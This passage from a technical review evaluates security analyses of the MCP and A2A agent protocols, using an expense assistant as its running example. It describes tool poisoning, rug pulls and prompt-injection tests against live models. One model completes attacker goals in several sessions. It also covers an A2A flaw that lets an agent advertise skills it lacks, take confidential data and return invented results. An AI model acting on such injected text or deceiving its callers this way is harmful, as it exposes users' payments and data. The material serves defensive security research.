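Huang and colleagues applied STRIDE to five parts of an MCP system, including the host and the authorization server, and listed 57 threats. They scored the threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. These scores are judgements rather than measured rates, but a team can use them to decide what to test first.

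*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that STRIDE doesn't naturally describe attacks on a model's reasoning. For example, the paper's own taxonomy classifies tool poisoning as tampering, but the operator of a hostile server who writes a poisoned definition hasn't tampered with anyone's data. STRIDE is more useful for reminding a team to consider logs and outages as well as theft.

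The same researchers (Shen, Toyoda and Leung) had published that taxonomy, *MCP-38*, in March 2026. They divided MCP into four surfaces (user interaction, client, protocol and server) and asked what an attacker could control at each. They kept a threat only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. This left 38 threats, which they grouped by the kind of fix each needs.

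MCP-38 is detailed enough to use as a checklist. For example, it separates poisoned descriptions from poisoned parameter schemas, so a team that checks only descriptions can see what it missed. But many of its threats, such as path traversal, excessive permissions and approval fatigue, also exist without MCP. Its closest category to the false invoice covers outside content with embedded instructions, but the invoice contains no instructions. Shen and colleagues report that five security tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their table of those tools lists only ten different threats.

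The OWASP Foundation, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a shorter list. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still marked as a beta version, covers these risks:

- exposed tokens and other secrets
- permissions that grow over time
- tool poisoning
- compromised dependencies
- command injection
- prompt injection
- weak authentication and authorization
- missing logs
- servers that staff run without approval
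- context shared too widely between tasks, users or agents

OWASP uses "tool poisoning" for both hostile tool outputs and compromised tools, while Shen and colleagues list poisoned descriptions and poisoned content separately. A team that combines the two lists has to choose one definition first, or it may count the same attack twice.

The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), guidance for organisations that adopt MCP, warns of rug pulls. It recommends that organisations group tools by data sensitivity, send outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, and scan their own networks for unapproved servers.

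For the expense assistant, grouping by sensitivity would put the payment tool in a different zone from the email tool. That is sensible, but every invoice requires some data to cross between the zones, so the team still has to decide exactly what may cross, perhaps only a supplier's number and an amount. NSA also advises organisations to prefer a local server for private data. This keeps the data off another company's machines but puts that company's code on the organisation's own, so the server needs the sandboxing that NSA recommends separately.

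| | STRIDE | MCP-38 | OWASP | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text that steers the model | No category of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools that change after approval | No category of its own | Yes | Only as tampering with the supply chain | Yes |
| Users who approve out of habit | No | Yes | No | No |
| Denial of service | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sampling and MCP Apps | No | No category of their own | No category of their own | No section of their own |
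| MCP revision | None, since it is a general method | Not named | Not named | 2025-11-25 |
| Comparison with function calling | No | No | No | No |

All four are useful for the second and third steps of the procedure. They help much less with the fifth, because none gives a method for identifying which risks would remain if a team stopped using MCP.

### Testing properties in running software

Two permission systems blocked all 18 of Liu's scripted attacks, and other teams can reuse the method that came with them. Liu began with eight properties that should hold even if the model follows a hostile instruction. The right-hand column applies them to the expense assistant.

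| Property | What it means for the expense assistant |
|---|---|
| Descriptions don't grant authority | No tool description can permit a payment |
| Approval doesn't replace permission | Clicking "yes" can't authorise a payment that company rules forbid |
| Trusted software identifies the resource | The register determines which account belongs to a supplier, whatever the model claims |
| Permissions belong to a particular caller | One employee can't use another's permission |
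| Permissions have limits | Permission to pay one supplier doesn't cover others and can expire |
| Software checks explicit transfers of labelled data | A transfer marked as payroll data can't go to the email tool |
| Every refusal leaves a record | The log shows who asked for a blocked payment and why it failed |
| Approvals and protocol data fit the current request | An approval works once, for one invoice |

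Without permission checks, all 18 attacks succeeded. When the setup checked descriptions, resource owners and message headers, and the operator approved every prompt, 11 succeeded. When the operator instead declined every high-risk prompt, only three succeeded, but the assistant completed only 14 of the 25 legitimate tasks. If the test had counted only attacks, this would have looked like a fairly good defence.

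Of the two systems that enforced all eight properties, one ran everything in a central program and the other split the checks between a gateway and a service. They blocked the same attacks, so the protection came from the checks rather than the central design. If Liu had compared the central program only with the unprotected setup, the design might have seemed responsible. Comparisons of MCP with function calling carry the same risk of mistaking an effect of the checks for an effect of the design.

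Liu also removed 16 checks one at a time. Removing the check for a matching permission let six more attacks through, but seven removals left the number of successful attacks unchanged. In six of those seven cases, a test aimed at the removed check showed what it had been preventing. The seventh was the audit log, which isn't meant to block anything. A check can therefore look useless because none of the attacks tested depended on it.

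#### Live models and real servers

Scripted attacks show what happens if a model obeys the attacker, but not how often models obey. Liu therefore ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with two live models. GPT-6.1 Sol received the hostile text in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted what the attacker wanted, so its results can't show whether the permission systems would have stopped it. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed the attacker's goal in four sessions without the permission systems. With them in place, it made ten calls toward that goal, all of which were blocked.

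The protection also blocked legitimate work. In a follow-up with three other models and no attacks, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks (99%) without permission checks and about 88% with either system. Liu took the permissions from AgentDojo's solutions to the tasks. A real company won't have such solutions, so its permissions will probably be looser or block more legitimate work.

Another experiment tested three ways of controlling data on real MCP servers, using prescribed calls. The first and simplest checks whether the agent is allowed to make each call. The second blocks further transfers for the rest of the session once the agent has read a secret. The third has a tool return a reference instead of the secret's text, so software can check where the reference goes.

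| What the agent tried | Permission for each call | Session limit | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a forbidden file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret it already knew as plain text | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |

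An expense assistant that is allowed to reply to suppliers could therefore leak bank details in a reply, even if the company checks permission for every call. References would prevent this without stopping ordinary replies, but only for details that reach the model as references. They wouldn't protect an account number the model has already read in an invoice.

### Searching a specification for missing rules

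Running tests can't show whether a weakness comes from the software or from the rules it follows. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, looked for weaknesses in the rules themselves. They studied Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 for agents that delegate tasks to other agents, and analysed version 1.0.0 in three stages:

1. Language models turned the specification into 929 formal statements, and the researchers checked the result.
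2. Software and language models combined the relevant statements into a state machine, which lists the conditions an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The final version has 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. A language model searched the state machine for possible attacks and then tried to disprove each one. The researchers reviewed those that survived.

To count as a weakness, an attack had to follow a possible path through the state machine, violate a security goal stated in the specification and depend on a missing rule. It also had to work even when everyone met every requirement, followed every recommendation and switched on every optional safeguard.

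Lotfi and colleagues found eleven such weaknesses. One arises because A2A requires permission checks for tasks but not for contexts. An agent stores a client's conversation under a context ID, and another logged-in client who knows the ID can start a new task in the same context. The agent then answers using the first client's history. Another weakness lets an agent advertise skills it doesn't have, receive confidential data for a task and return invented results.

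These findings show that software can follow the A2A specification and still be vulnerable, not that all A2A software is vulnerable. A developer can check who owns a context even though the specification doesn't require it. Lotfi and colleagues confirmed three of the weaknesses in formal models but left reproducing the findings in running agents to future work.

The automated stages accepted 16 attacks, but when the researchers reviewed them, they confirmed only 11, rejected four and found one to be a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, that gives a precision of 73.3%. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found, implies that this share was 100%. But the researchers reviewed only attacks that their own system had proposed, so the score doesn't account for any weaknesses the system missed, and there may well be some. On 14 other protocols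 with known state machines, the method recovered about 70% of the transitions on average.

The state machine still seems to have helped a lot. When the researchers gave a language model only the specification, it proposed nine attacks, and none passed the review. Some broke rules that the model had overlooked, and the others failed for other reasons.

A team could draw a much smaller state machine for the expense assistant, in which an invoice moves from received to awaiting approval, then to approved, then to paid. The team would then look for a path on which the account or the amount changes between approval and payment.

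The team should run this search twice, first assuming that servers meet only the protocol's requirements, and then that they also follow its recommendations. The attacks that disappear in the second search show which recommendations the team should demand that the payment company follow. Searching only under Lotfi and colleagues' full-compliance rule would hide some practical risks. For example, MCP's 28 July 2026 revision only recommends tying returned state to the original request. Under the rule, the team would assume that the payment server does this, but a real server might not.

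### Errors that distort an analysis

A security analysis should distinguish flaws in a specification from programming mistakes. Some analyses blame the specification for both. Shen and colleagues use CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the connector mcp-remote, to argue that MCP needs its own taxonomy of threats. A hostile server could send the connector a crafted login address that made it run a command. This is ordinary command injection, and a developer can fix it without changing the protocol. MCP did contribute to the exposure, because clients have to accept login addresses from servers they may not trust. But the specification is not the source of the flaw, because software that followed it and handled the address safely would not be vulnerable.

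Analysts also work from outdated revisions. A March 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues cites the specification as a November 2024 document and describes its original web transport, which MCP had replaced a year before the paper came out. NSA's report used the revision that was current at publication, but parts of it are now out of date. For example, it warns that MCP doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity. The July 2026 revision has no sessions, so a team should instead ask whether handles and returned state are tied to an identity.

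A public tool list is not a flaw in itself. MCP-38 includes "Tool Manifest Reconnaissance" among its threats because a server shows its tools' names and parameters to any client that connects. Liu counts a visible list as a violation only if the system's owner has chosen to restrict it. Liu's rule is better because knowing that a payment tool exists doesn't give anyone permission to use it. But the list becomes a problem if a description contains a password or the address of an internal system, or if the server relies on secrecy instead of checking permissions.

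The most common way to overstate MCP's effect is to leave out the baseline. Shen and colleagues write that agents connected through MCP are "significantly more susceptible" to indirect prompt injection, but the passage gives no attack success rate for agents with or without MCP. If the expense assistant pays 5% of false invoices when it uses MCP servers, the company can't tell whether replacing those servers would help until it tests the same invoices with its own functions and compares the rates.
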